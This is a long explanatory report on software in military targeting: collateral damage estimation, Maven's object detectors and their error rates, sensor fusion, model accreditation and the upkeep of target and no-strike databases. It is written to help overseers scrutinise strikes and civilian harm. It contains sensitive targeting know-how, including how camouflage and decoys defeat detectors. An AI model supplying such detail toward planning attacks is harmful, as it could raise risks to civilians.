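# Automation in Military Targeting: Collateral Damage Estimation, Geospatial Analysis and Human Reliance on Software

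## The targeting cycle and the software used in it

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack and how, and checking what the attack did. Armed forces do this in a repeated sequence called the targeting cycle. Commanders set objectives, their staff develop targets and analyse the means and risks of attack, a commander decides, a unit strikes, and the staff assess the result.

Software is used in nearly every step of the targeting cycle. Programs pick out vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite images, store records of targets and protected places, rank targets, estimate how many civilians a strike could harm, and compare pictures from before and after it. Researchers call these programs decision-support systems because they gather or analyse information or make recommendations, and leave the formal decision to a person. Some of this software is old. Collateral damage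 estimation (CDE) is the stepwise method for judging whether a strike would harm civilians or civilian objects nearby. In 2009, US analysts learning CDE spent four of their forty course hours on an automated tool, according to the Joint Staff's briefing slides, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009).

### One pass through the cycle

The following case, including its figures, is invented to illustrate the cycle. An intelligence cell suspects that an armed group keeps rockets in a single-storey building on the edge of a town. The building was a furniture workshop until two years ago. Trucks now stop there after dark, and one informant has mentioned crates. Three houses stand 30, 55 and 120 metres east of the workshop wall, and a clinic stands 200 metres to the north.

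US doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the cycle into six phases. The commander starts by setting objectives, in this case to stop rocket fire on a supply road. The commander also gives guidance on priorities, the criteria for identifying targets and who may approve what.

Target development comes next. An intelligence analyst works out what the building is from the truck movements, the images and the informant. A targeteer, trained to develop, analyse and document targets for a commander, then compiles a file with the building's outline and coordinates, a description of what it does and an argument for why its loss would hurt the group. Other intelligence agencies vet the file. According to the Joint Staff's slides, they examine the identification, location and function of the target, among other things, and vote on it. Validation is a separate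 check of whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when the military may use force).

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, the staff compare the available means, some of which involve no explosives. A CDE analyst estimates what each explosive option would do to the houses and the clinic. A military lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement. Then the commander decides or passes the decision to someone with more authority. The unit that receives the task plans the mission, checks the target's identification again, and carries the mission out. The last phase, combat assessment, covers whether the rocket fire dropped and what happened to the houses.

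The phases overlap in practice, and other armed forces divide the cycle differently. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several national doctrines into four phases and stress that work often returns to earlier phases.

The commander's approval gets most of the public attention, but it follows many smaller judgements by other people. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Each specialist also takes some of the previous specialist's work on trust. Positive identification, for example, means reasonable certainty that the object or person to be struck is a lawful military target. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike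 and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the US instruction on the subject, the CDE analyst is not responsible for establishing it, but should confirm that somebody has and must stop if nobody has. This check confirms that the step took place but does little to catch a poorly made identification.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Everything above assumes that the staff have time. Doctrine calls this deliberate targeting. The staff know the target exists and plan action against it in advance, either for a set time or "on call", with the plan ready but the time not yet fixed. The workshop suits this approach because it will not move. Analysts can watch it for weeks, build up a pattern of life (the observed habits of presence and movement at a place) and ask for better images.

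Dynamic targeting is the pursuit of targets that the staff did not select during the current cycle, usually within the 24-hour period of operations already under way. For example, a drone crew might see men loading long crates from the workshop onto a truck that will be gone in minutes. For such targets, crews and controllers go through a shorter sequence: find, fix (establish the location), track, target, engage and assess.

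The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold deliberate and dynamic targeting to the same general standards of rigour, but accept that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. They call for enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, which leaves much to the judgement of the staff on duty.

The way civilian harm is estimated changes too. Certified analysts in an operations centre do a formal CDE, while a field CDE typically comes from aircrew, a forward observer or a controller directing aircraft from the ground, and is usually spoken over the radio. The 2015 instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff describes the field version as "a degraded mode of CDE" with more room for risk. It calls for a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain and a record for later review. An overseer reviewing a dynamic strike should ask for that record early, because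 an unrecorded spoken estimate is very hard to reconstruct.

More time does not guarantee a better answer, though. A planned strike has a thicker file, but the information in it is sometimes older. A file on the workshop that was right in March can be wrong in June if the group has moved out and a carpenter has moved back in.

### Three kinds of tool

Nadibaidze and colleagues use "AI" only for systems that learn from data, while press reports tend to use it for all the software in the cycle. The distinction is useful to anyone checking the work, because systems that learn from data fail in different ways from other software.

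**Calculators** apply fixed rules, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of working out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Most of the CDE method works like this, using distances from a table, an area on a map and some multiplication. An overseer can redo the sum, but that will not reveal whether the inputs were right or what the method leaves out. The Joint Staff listed the omissions in 2009: weapon malfunction, operational delivery errors, altered tactics, and people or property passing through without anyone knowing. The figure for the workshop could therefore be calculated correctly and still not account for a wedding party walking past.

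The analyst's choice of software also matters. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness validates the tools that compute or display these distances. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution in a footnote that common line-of-sight programs may not reproduce weapon effects accurately, so a neat circle from an ordinary mapping program is weaker evidence than it looks.

**Machine-learning detectors** find things in images or other sensor data. Engineers give the program many labelled examples, rather than a rule for what a truck looks like, and it adjusts its internal parameters until its labels mostly match the ones given. On a new image it returns a label, usually with a score. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017, began by using such detectors on drone video from the Middle East, which amounted to more than 4 million hours by 2019. An overseer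 has no calculation to redo, and instead needs to know how often the detector was right on similar images, with the same terrain, season and sensor. Blanchard and Bruun point out that AI systems are prone to fail outside the conditions their designers had in mind. A detector with an excellent record on desert roads may do badly in the workshop's town.

**Platforms and language models** combine data from different sources and make recommendations. The best-known platform is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces and NATO use to combine data and run targeting tools. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists Maven tools for tasks including spotting objects, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes afterwards. It also cites press reports that Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside the system during US strikes on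 Iran.

A platform that contains calculators and detectors passes on their errors, and it can add its own through the sources it leaves out or the order in which it shows information. If a language model writes the summary, a tired reader may mistake its fluent prose for analysis. To check the summary, someone has to trace each statement to its source, such as a truck count to a particular detector run or a claim about crates to a single informant. The overseer has no evidence for a statement that can't be traced this way.

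Tools also differ in the purpose of their output, which Nadibaidze and colleagues divide into describing, predicting and recommending. This purpose does not depend on how the tool works. For example, a fixed-rule program can recommend a course of action, and a learning system may only label a roof.

### Five questions before a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff build the CDE method around five questions that staff must answer before engaging any target. In paraphrase, with the software that bears on each:

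1. *Has someone positively identified the target?* Detectors and platforms help here. A detector can mark the trucks, and a platform can put them on one screen with the informant's report. "Weapons store" is still an inference that an analyst draws from them.
2. *Are there civilians, protected places, human shields or hazards such as chemical plumes within the weapon's reach?* This is work for a calculator and a database. The program draws the collateral hazard area, the zone on the map around the target where the risk to people or buildings is unacceptable, and the analyst looks for what lies inside it. The clinic should be on the no-strike list, the register of protected places for the area. If it isn't, someone has to spot it in an image, and a detector may help.
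3. *Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still do the job?* Calculators again, with tables of weapon effects behind them. Some platforms go further and propose matches between targets and available forces.
4. *If not, how many civilian casualties should the commander expect?* A calculator multiplies the affected area by an estimated population density and a casualty factor. The multiplication is trivial, and nearly all the uncertainty sits in the density. How many people sleep in the house at 30 metres?
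5. *Is the expected harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and do the rules require a higher commander to decide?* Software can handle part of the second half, by comparing the estimate with a casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which the decision must go higher. The first half is the legal test of proportionality, which commanders have to weigh themselves.

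The calculations and the most mature software are in the middle of the list, but most of the trouble seems to be at the top. The Joint Chiefs write in a footnote to the first question that, according to operational feedback, "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". They give no figures, and the remark is now more than a decade old. If this still holds, even a flawless estimate of harm to the neighbours gives little protection against the most common cause of these incidents, because the method counts civilians around the target, and those inside it only where the target also has a civilian use. A family living in a workshop that the file wrongly lists as a weapons store would appear in neither count. RUSI describes what looks like a recent case, the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians and appears to have resulted from faulty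 historical data.

The wording of the first question has changed. In the 2009 version an analyst had to ask "Can I PID the object I want to affect?" (PID is positive identification). In the 2015 version the question is whether identification "has" been established. The Joint Chiefs explain that they changed it because identification is not primarily the CDE analyst's task. This division of labour is sensible, but it means an overseer has to find out who made the identification and on what evidence.

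### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish it from decision-support tools by when it is used and how it causes harm. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase, while decision-support tools can be used throughout the targeting cycle, though they think the use of these tools to set high-level objectives is still more an aspiration than a reality.

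If software mistakes a furniture van outside the workshop for a rocket truck, an autonomous weapon set to target rocket trucks will attack the van unless something interrupts it. A decision-support system will mark the van on a screen, and harm follows only if a person believes the mark and acts on it. The safeguard to inspect in decision support is therefore whether the user can challenge, correct or ignore the output and has time to do so. People also make decisions about autonomous weapons, but they do so earlier and in general terms, for a type of target rather than a particular van.

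The same system can fall on either side of the line these definitions draw, depending on its mode. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air defence system. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target on its own. The product name therefore doesn't show whether an operator made the decision, and the record needs to show which mode was on at the time.

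Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support", because it presumes that the tool improves the human decision, while in their view the tool sometimes appears to diminish the human role. They argue that having a person in the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. This is a fair objection to ending the inquiry at "a human decides". The distinction still holds, because with decision support someone had at least a moment to say no, and an investigator can ask what that person saw and how long they had.

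### What the public can know

Much of this subject is secret, and the public material is uneven and often old. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the 2015 instruction as not approved for public release. People outside government can now read it, but not the current edition. The American Civil Liberties Union's freedom-of-information files contain the Joint Chiefs' earlier instruction, *CJCSI 3160.01* (2009), and the 2009 slides.

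Old editions are useful for understanding the logic of the method but unreliable for its details. The 2015 edition lists thirteen changes from the 2012 edition, including the removal of one analysis from the second of the method's five levels and new procedures for large buildings with both military and civilian uses. Some steps have probably changed since 2015 as well, so judging a recent strike against that edition could be misleading.

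The software is even harder to observe. Nadibaidze and colleagues relied on press investigations, company statements and academic studies. They caution that they could not independently verify these accounts, and that it is often difficult to tell which technology a system contains or at what stage it was used. RUSI likewise reports that the degree of human oversight over the AI-enabled functions used in the strikes on Iran remains unclear.

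Published procedure is also only weak evidence of what a particular cell did on a particular night, so an overseer needs the cell's own records. The 2015 instruction requires the CDE analyst to note every assumption when briefing the commander on the estimate and to include those assumptions in the electronic target folder, so the folder is the first record to request.

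## Finding objects in images and sensor data

Many entries in a target folder start with a picture. If the file on the workshop records three trucks outside at 02:10 one night, an analyst may have counted them by eye, but often a detector marks them first and the analyst then agrees or disagrees. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) supplies the armed forces with maps and imagery analysis. One of its officials, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, said in June 2026 that an analyst there begins by running computer vision (software that picks out objects in pictures) over the image, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Speaking as the agency's director, Whitworth (2025) spoke of millions of detections a day in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*.

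### From labelled pictures to boxes

To train an algorithm, people first look through old images, draw a box round each object of interest and give it a label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "aircraft". This is slow and expensive. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book *Project Maven* by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. The headline of a 2024 Federal News Network article, *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition*, indicates the sums involved.

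Engineers feed the labelled images to a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. The training software repeatedly measures how far the network's boxes and labels are from the human ones and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. The engineers then test the network on labelled images kept out of training. If those images come from the same region and months as the training set, a good result is weak evidence that the network will work in other places or at other times.

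A new satellite image is usually too large for the network to process whole, so the software cuts it into tiles. The network proposes many boxes on each tile, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box that scores below a cut-off called the *confidence threshold*. It then removes duplicate boxes around the same object and converts the remaining boxes into map positions. The analyst sees a box on the image labelled, for example, "truck 0.87".

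A detection score of 0.87 is a probability only if someone has checked that about 87 in 100 boxes with scores near 0.87 are right, but people tend to read it as one anyway. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting program in 2021 was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while its confidence was 90 percent. The general who described the test said the program had been trained on the wrong data. Anyone who used the score to decide which detections needed a second look would have skipped most of the errors.

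The network can only return labels from a fixed list. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson says that an early phase of Project Maven aimed to tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft found the finer categories too hard and cut the list to two labels, people and vehicles. Experienced drone screeners could distinguish a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, she says, while the algorithms sometimes had as few as three pixels to work with. Manson adds that this early case does not represent today's algorithms. The list of labels behind any detection is still worth checking, since a mark reading "person" means much less if "armed person" was never an option.

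### Precision, recall and the threshold

*Precision* is the share of a detector's alerts that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the real objects it finds. A detector can do well on one and badly on the other.

In a hypothetical district, images show 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military. A detector with 90 percent recall finds 90 of the military vehicles and misses 10. It also wrongly marks 2 percent of the 9,900 civilian vehicles as military, which makes 198 false alarms. The analyst receives 288 alerts, of which 90 are correct, so precision is about 31 percent.

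Even a 2 percent false-alarm rate produces many false alarms here, because it applies to a group 99 times the size of the one the analyst is looking for. An overall accuracy figure does not show this. If accuracy means the share of all vehicles that the software labels correctly, this detector scores 97.9 percent, while a program that never marked anything would score 99 percent.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The figures below are also invented, and are for the same district and detector.

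| Threshold | Military vehicles found | Military vehicles missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 990 | 9% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70% |

No row is correct for every purpose. If the detector only tells an analyst which of a thousand images to open first, a false alarm wastes a minute of the analyst's time, and the low setting may be sensible. If the alerts go straight onto a list of possible targets, the same setting puts 990 civilian vehicles on it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, experts advised the Pentagon before it set up Project Maven to look for a narrow problem where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. Sorting drone video fitted that advice fairly well. A threshold chosen for sorting video may not suit a later use, and the use can change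 without anyone touching the software.

Precision also depends on how common military vehicles are in the area. On a front line where 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are military, the detector at its middle setting returns 900 true alerts and 180 false ones, so 83 percent of its alerts are correct. In a quiet province where only 10 of the 10,000 are military, the same detector at the same setting returns 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so about 4 percent are correct. A precision figure from one theatre therefore applies to another only if military vehicles are about as common there.

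Analysts see the false alarms every day and can count them, but the 10 missed vehicles produce no alert and no record. Recall therefore stays unknown until someone searches every part of a sample of the images by eye and compares the results with the detector's. If a unit can give its detector's precision but not its recall, usually nobody has done that search.

### Adding radar, signals and video

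Detections are usually soon combined with other data. Maven brings satellite images, drone feeds, radar data and signals intelligence (intercepted radio and other emissions) into a single interface, according to Military Times. The basic step is matching reports by place and time. If an image detection, a radar return and a radio transmission come from the same spot within a few minutes, the software can show them as one object with three sources.

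This can help a great deal. In the example with 288 alerts, a receiver might pick up military radio traffic beside 60 percent of the military vehicles and 5 percent of the civilian ones (these numbers are also invented). If the analyst keeps only the alerts with radio traffic, 54 true alerts and about 10 false ones remain. Precision rises from 31 to 84 percent, but the analyst discards the alerts for 36 military vehicles.

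The gain from combining the two sources depends on them failing for different reasons. Suppose most of the falsely marked vehicles are delivery vans parked beside a barracks. The receiver will then pick up the barracks' radios near perhaps half of them, leaving 99 false alarms along with the 54 true alerts. Precision is now about 35 percent, hardly better than before, even though every remaining alert has two sources. The number of sources is therefore poor evidence unless someone has considered whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

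Software can also match a radio signal to the wrong object. Radio direction-finding may locate a transmitter only to within a few hundred metres, and in a town that area holds many vehicles. A truck can transmit and then drive off before the satellite passes, so the software matches its signal to whatever is there when the image is taken.

In video, software can follow a detected object from frame to frame and build a track, which can show that a truck came from a depot or a farm. When the truck passes under a bridge or behind trees, the software may continue the track on a different truck and attach everything recorded before the gap to the wrong vehicle. Repeated detections in a long clip are also not separate confirmations. If a detector mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher in one frame, it will probably do so in the next 500, because the picture has barely changed.

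Someone checking a combined detection should ask to see each source separately, with its own time and margin of error in position, because a merged icon does not show these details.

### Maven's published accuracy

Few public figures exist for the accuracy of Maven's detectors, and they come from different tests. The earliest is favorable, at about 80 percent accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and types of building. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One, the Maven team's first algorithm reached that level within a week of being sent to the Middle East in December 2017 to work on video from ScanEagle drones.

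Military Times traces the later figure of about 60 percent to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, which gave 60 percent for Maven overall, less than 30 percent for Maven in bad weather or poor visibility, and 84 percent for human analysts. These analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a short account on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI.

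Military Times reports that Maven "can correctly identify objects" at a rate of 60 percent, but does not make clear whether that is precision, recall or some mixture. Four alerts in ten are wrong if the figure is precision, whereas if it is recall, the detector misses four objects in ten and an overseer still does not know how many alerts are false. The fall from 80 to 60 percent does not show that the software got worse, because recognizing a few broad categories in drone video is easier than recognizing a long list of military equipment.

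Human analysts did better than the software, but they were still wrong, or missed things, about one time in six. The 24-point gap between them applies only to the overall result, because Military Times gives no human figure for bad weather, and people also see less through snow and haze.

Software finds objects faster than people do. *Point, click, destroy* describes a case in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it marked the man in under a second. This is a good argument for using software to watch for civilians, but a single clip, chosen for its striking result, can't show how often the software would miss a civilian altogether.

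The detectors have probably improved. Manson told Democracy Now! that they began to improve markedly during US support for Ukraine in 2022, and she recounts how a US tip about a mobile missile launcher led to a Ukrainian hit 18 minutes later. But such accounts leave out wrong tips and missed launchers, so they do not show how often the detectors are right. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a town of 20 square kilometres would yield about 200 incorrect detections on each pass.

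For 2025, Whitworth reported that the delay in running NGA's models had fallen by 80 percent in a year, and he said the best measure of the year was how quickly they reached a prediction. That figure does not measure how many predictions were right. The 2026 figures come from Manson's book, and the review does not date the tests behind them. The 60 percent figure was published in early 2024 and describes even older models, so it is a poor basis for claims about what Maven can or can't do today. Someone investigating a 2026 strike needs the test results for the model version that ran that day.

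### New terrain, snow, camouflage and decoys

A network learns whatever distinguishes the labelled objects in its training images, which may include their surroundings. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models that had succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, because people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Early versions also made errors that no person would make, labelling clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, trees as people and rocks as buildings.

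A network recognises a class of object less well when it appears rarely in the training data, as Bode and Bhila (2024) explain in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*. They argue that war makes this worse because chaotic situations offer too few points of comparison. They also note that Maven's first labelling effort served the campaign against Islamic State, so its developers had certain groups of people in mind. If a military data set holds thousands of pickup trucks and a handful of ambulances, a network trained on it is more likely to misidentify the ambulances. Engineers can add artificial images of the rare class, but these help only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

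Opponents can also reduce detection on purpose by using camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This fits the drop in bad weather, since a net and a snowstorm both hide the outline that the network learned. He thinks automation works well in large offensives against targets without camouflage. Fixed bases may therefore be easier to detect, though detecting a building does not show what it is currently used for.

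Camouflage lowers a detector's recall, and decoys lead it to mark objects that are not real targets. A good dummy tank has the shape of a tank, which is what the detector was trained to recognize. Raising the detection threshold cannot reliably remove these errors, because a convincing dummy may score as high as the real vehicle. Analysts need to look for evidence that does not depend on the object's appearance, such as heat or tracks in the ground, before they accept a detection.

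Failures of this kind can be surprisingly quiet. The software goes on drawing boxes, and the scores may stay high, as they did in the Air Force test. Several signs are nevertheless available to someone with access to the logs:

- The number of alerts per square kilometre jumps or collapses when the unit moves or the season changes, although nothing else suggests that the enemy has.
- Analysts start rejecting a larger share of the alerts, or the rejections pile up in one class or one type of ground.
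- Detections appear where the object could not be, such as a vehicle on a roof or in the sky.
- On a fresh sample of local images that people have searched by eye, the detector finds far fewer objects than it found in its original test.

Only the last of these reveals missed objects, but it also takes the most work, so a unit in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

Retraining is the usual remedy. As an indication of the effort involved, *Point, click, destroy* says that in 2021–22 the Maven team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Retraining can also reinforce a model's mistakes. According to MeriTalk, NGA structures its analysts' observations and feeds them back into its AI systems. The next model improves when analysts correct mistakes, but a mistake that tired analysts approve can become a training example. Bode and Bhila warn of this kind of loop,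 in which a system's own errors strengthen its bias.

### Model approval at the geospatial agency

NGA has responded to these problems with an accreditation scheme. The agency manages the development of Maven's computer-vision models from start to finish, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). In August 2024, NGA announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM (GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, the analysis of imagery and map data). Whitworth linked the scheme to positive identification and said that identification errors could lead to an apology on behalf of the nation.

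The examiners look mainly at how a developer works. NGA (2024) describes accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". NGA also set up responsible AI training for people who code or use such models, and they are asked to sign a pledge at the end. According to Whitworth, by May 2025 the agency had settled the criteria for its *model card*, the document that sets out what a model is for and how its makers tested it, and had accredited two models. One serves NGA's part of Maven, and the other came from a partner in the intelligence community.

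The announcement sets no minimum precision or recall and does not list the terrains or seasons that a test must cover. Such requirements may exist in classified criteria. Judging by the public record, however, accreditation means only that a model's makers tested it by a sound procedure, so an accredited detector could still perform badly in places the tests did not cover.

It is also unclear whether models must be accredited before they are used. Whitworth called accreditation an open invitation to others and promised that it would not resemble an onerous "authority-to-operate", the formal security approval that government software needs. Two accredited models is also far fewer than the two dozen algorithms that Maven's team had picked for Ukraine alone. In 2026 the agency widened the scheme and invited companies to put their models through a 90-day validation process, according to ISS Tracker's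 *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

Even a quick approval of ninety days is very slow for a battlefield. In the same 2025 speech, Whitworth praised a field kit that lets troops train a new model for their own needs in hours or days. If soldiers retrain a model after its accreditation, the certificate no longer describes the model in use. The record of a detection should therefore include the exact model version and who last changed it.

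NGA also buys finished detections. Under a 2025 contract, the satellite company Maxar supplies automated detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars within hours of taking the image, and works with another firm, Enabled Intelligence, to validate its models (Taylor, 2025, *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*). Validation by the seller's partner may work well, but an overseer would want to know whether the agency repeats the tests on images it chooses itself.

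### A vehicle and the people in it

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in North Carolina in the summer of 2020 in which a program scanned satellite images, picked out a tank and asked soldiers to confirm it. They did, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The program and the soldiers had correctly identified the target, a decommissioned tank used for the exercise, as a tank, but that label does not indicate whether a tank still belongs to a fighting force.

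Civilian vehicles are especially hard to identify because a car looks the same whoever is driving it. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was on his way home with two friends after a day at an olive press. Most US surveillance was pointed at the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Helicopters hit the three men's vehicle. Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

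The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Maven's role that night became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a version of the same article for the monitoring group Airwars. The claim that a detection came before the attack therefore rests on Manson's reporting alone, and the military has published nothing that would let outsiders test it.

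If the account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had failed to find. This would count as a true detection in a test of Maven's accuracy, and a better detector would have found the same vehicle sooner. The harm came from what people concluded about the men inside. No public source shows what the commander saw besides the detection, or whether the mark on the screen made a moving vehicle near a raid look more suspicious.

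An investigator with access to the records could examine whether the detection took the place of positive identification. The logs should show when the box appeared, its label and score, and which classes the model could assign. Radio recordings and video may show who looked at the vehicle afterwards, for how long, and what they reported about its behaviour. If the order to fire came a few seconds after the box appeared, and nobody described anything the men in the vehicle did, the detection took the place of positive identification.

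## Keeping locations, target records and no-strike lists correct

A car like Barakat's is on an analyst's screen for a few minutes and nobody keeps a file on it, but an analyst may enter a barracks in a database years before anyone plans to attack it. The staff who later select that entry rely on its location and description still being right.

### What a target record holds

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, oversees the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), where US forces keep records of fixed sites, including both targets and protected places. When staff draw up a no-strike list from the database, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want each entry to include at least a country code, an identification number, a record status, a category code for the site's function, a name, coordinates and the method that produced them. If a site has several parts, a suffix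 distinguishes them. People who nominate a new place should also supply its outline, the accuracy of the coordinates and, if known, the number of staff and their working hours.

That minimum list has no field for the date of the newest image or of the last review. The database may store these dates, but someone reading a printed no-strike list may not see them.

The category code has the most influence, because staff search the database by code. In the invented workshop case, suppose an analyst changes the building's code from furniture-making to weapons storage. Every later search for weapons storage will return the building until somebody changes the code back, even if the rockets are gone.

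The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The DIA plans to replace the MIDB with an automated system called MARS, but the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson did not address them directly and described the work of the agency's analysts as thorough.

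### From a picture to coordinates

To turn a point in a satellite image into a position on the ground, software uses the satellite's position and the camera's direction to project a line from the camera through the chosen pixel. The point lies where that line meets the ground. Unless the camera was pointing straight down, the calculated position depends on the assumed height of the ground. With the camera tilted 30 degrees from vertical, a 10-metre error in that height moves the point about 6 metres sideways.

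A second image from another angle removes most of this problem, because the two lines of sight cross at only one point, which also gives the height. The Joint Chiefs rank a database of such stereo pairs first among coordinate sources. Positions worked out from several images come second, and single images that software has corrected for terrain come third. The Joint Chiefs warn that the coarser products near the bottom of the ranking are not accurate enough for automated CDE tools, so staff should use them only as a cue to look at better images.

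*Target location error* is the distance from the recorded coordinates within which a target's true position lies, at a stated probability. An error of 10 metres at 90 percent means that about one target in ten lies more than 10 metres from its coordinates. The probability has to be reported with the distance, because two offices could both report "10 metres" when one means at 50 percent and the other at 90 percent. If errors spread equally in all directions and follow a normal distribution, 10 metres at 50 percent is equivalent to about 18 metres at 90 percent.

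The Joint Chiefs ask for the same accuracy for protected places as for targets. A CDE program measures the distance between the two, so an error in a clinic's recorded location distorts the result as much as an error in the location of a targeted workshop.

Accurate coordinates do not show what a building is used for. They can be correct to the metre for a building that stopped being a barracks ten years ago.

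### How a place gets on and off the no-strike list

Under the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction, the commander responsible for a region approves its no-strike list, and a coordinator on the commander's staff manages it. Nominations can come from the armed services, intelligence agencies, allies and civilian parts of the US government. The Joint Chiefs stress the role of people outside the Pentagon in locating civilian sites, and tell commands to expect this information by fax, phone, e-mail or personal visit.

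Each nomination goes to the analytic centre responsible for that kind of site, which checks that the category code fits the site's function. The DIA's Operational Environment Analysis Division maintains the data on schools and on religious, cultural and historical sites, and its National Center for Medical Intelligence maintains the data on hospitals and clinics. The DIA also searches for database errors, such as a building recorded at the coordinates of the city centre, or two identification numbers for one place. If a place is at risk, a command may list it before verifying it.

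The instruction sorts protected facilities into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes embassies, places of worship, medical facilities, civilian schools, refugee camps, prisons, the premises of aid organisations, and dams or plants whose destruction could flood or poison an area. Category II covers homes, markets, stadiums, banks, most power stations and food stores. Most of the codes that every command must use to build its no-strike list come from Category I. In the workshop case, the clinic should therefore be on the list, but the three houses might not be, in which case the CDE analyst would have to find them in the imagery.

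A protected place can lose its status if an enemy uses it for military purposes. The command then adds a second, "hostile" code to the record, removes the place from the no-strike list, and documents the time and the reason. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can approve this, except when intelligence confirms military use and the strike can't wait, or when troops are taking fire from the place. The Joint Chiefs recommend periodic reviews afterwards. If the place shows no sign of returning to its old function after 12 months, the command should work with the analysts to delete the protected entry and leave only the military one.

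The instruction gives much less detail about a barracks that becomes a school. Someone has to notice the change and nominate the building for the no-strike list.

The command must also compare the no-strike list with the target list whenever either changes, and staff must check each target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. Staff will find a school this way if it appears on both lists, but not if the database still codes it as a barracks. They generate the first draft of the no-strike list by searching the database for protected codes, so the wrong code keeps the school off that list and puts it among the possible targets.

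The Joint Chiefs also require analysts to record each protected place inside a military base as a separate facility, with its own code, and to assume that it serves its protected function unless someone confirms otherwise. Under this rule, a school should have its own entry even if no wall separates it from the base.

### How records age

If 2 percent of the correct records in a database become wrong each year and nobody rechecks any, about 96 percent are still right after two years and about 82 percent (0.98^10) after ten. In a database of 1,000 sites, that leaves about 183 wrong entries. Rechecking every site every two years would keep the share of wrong records below about 4 percent, provided the reviewers caught every error.

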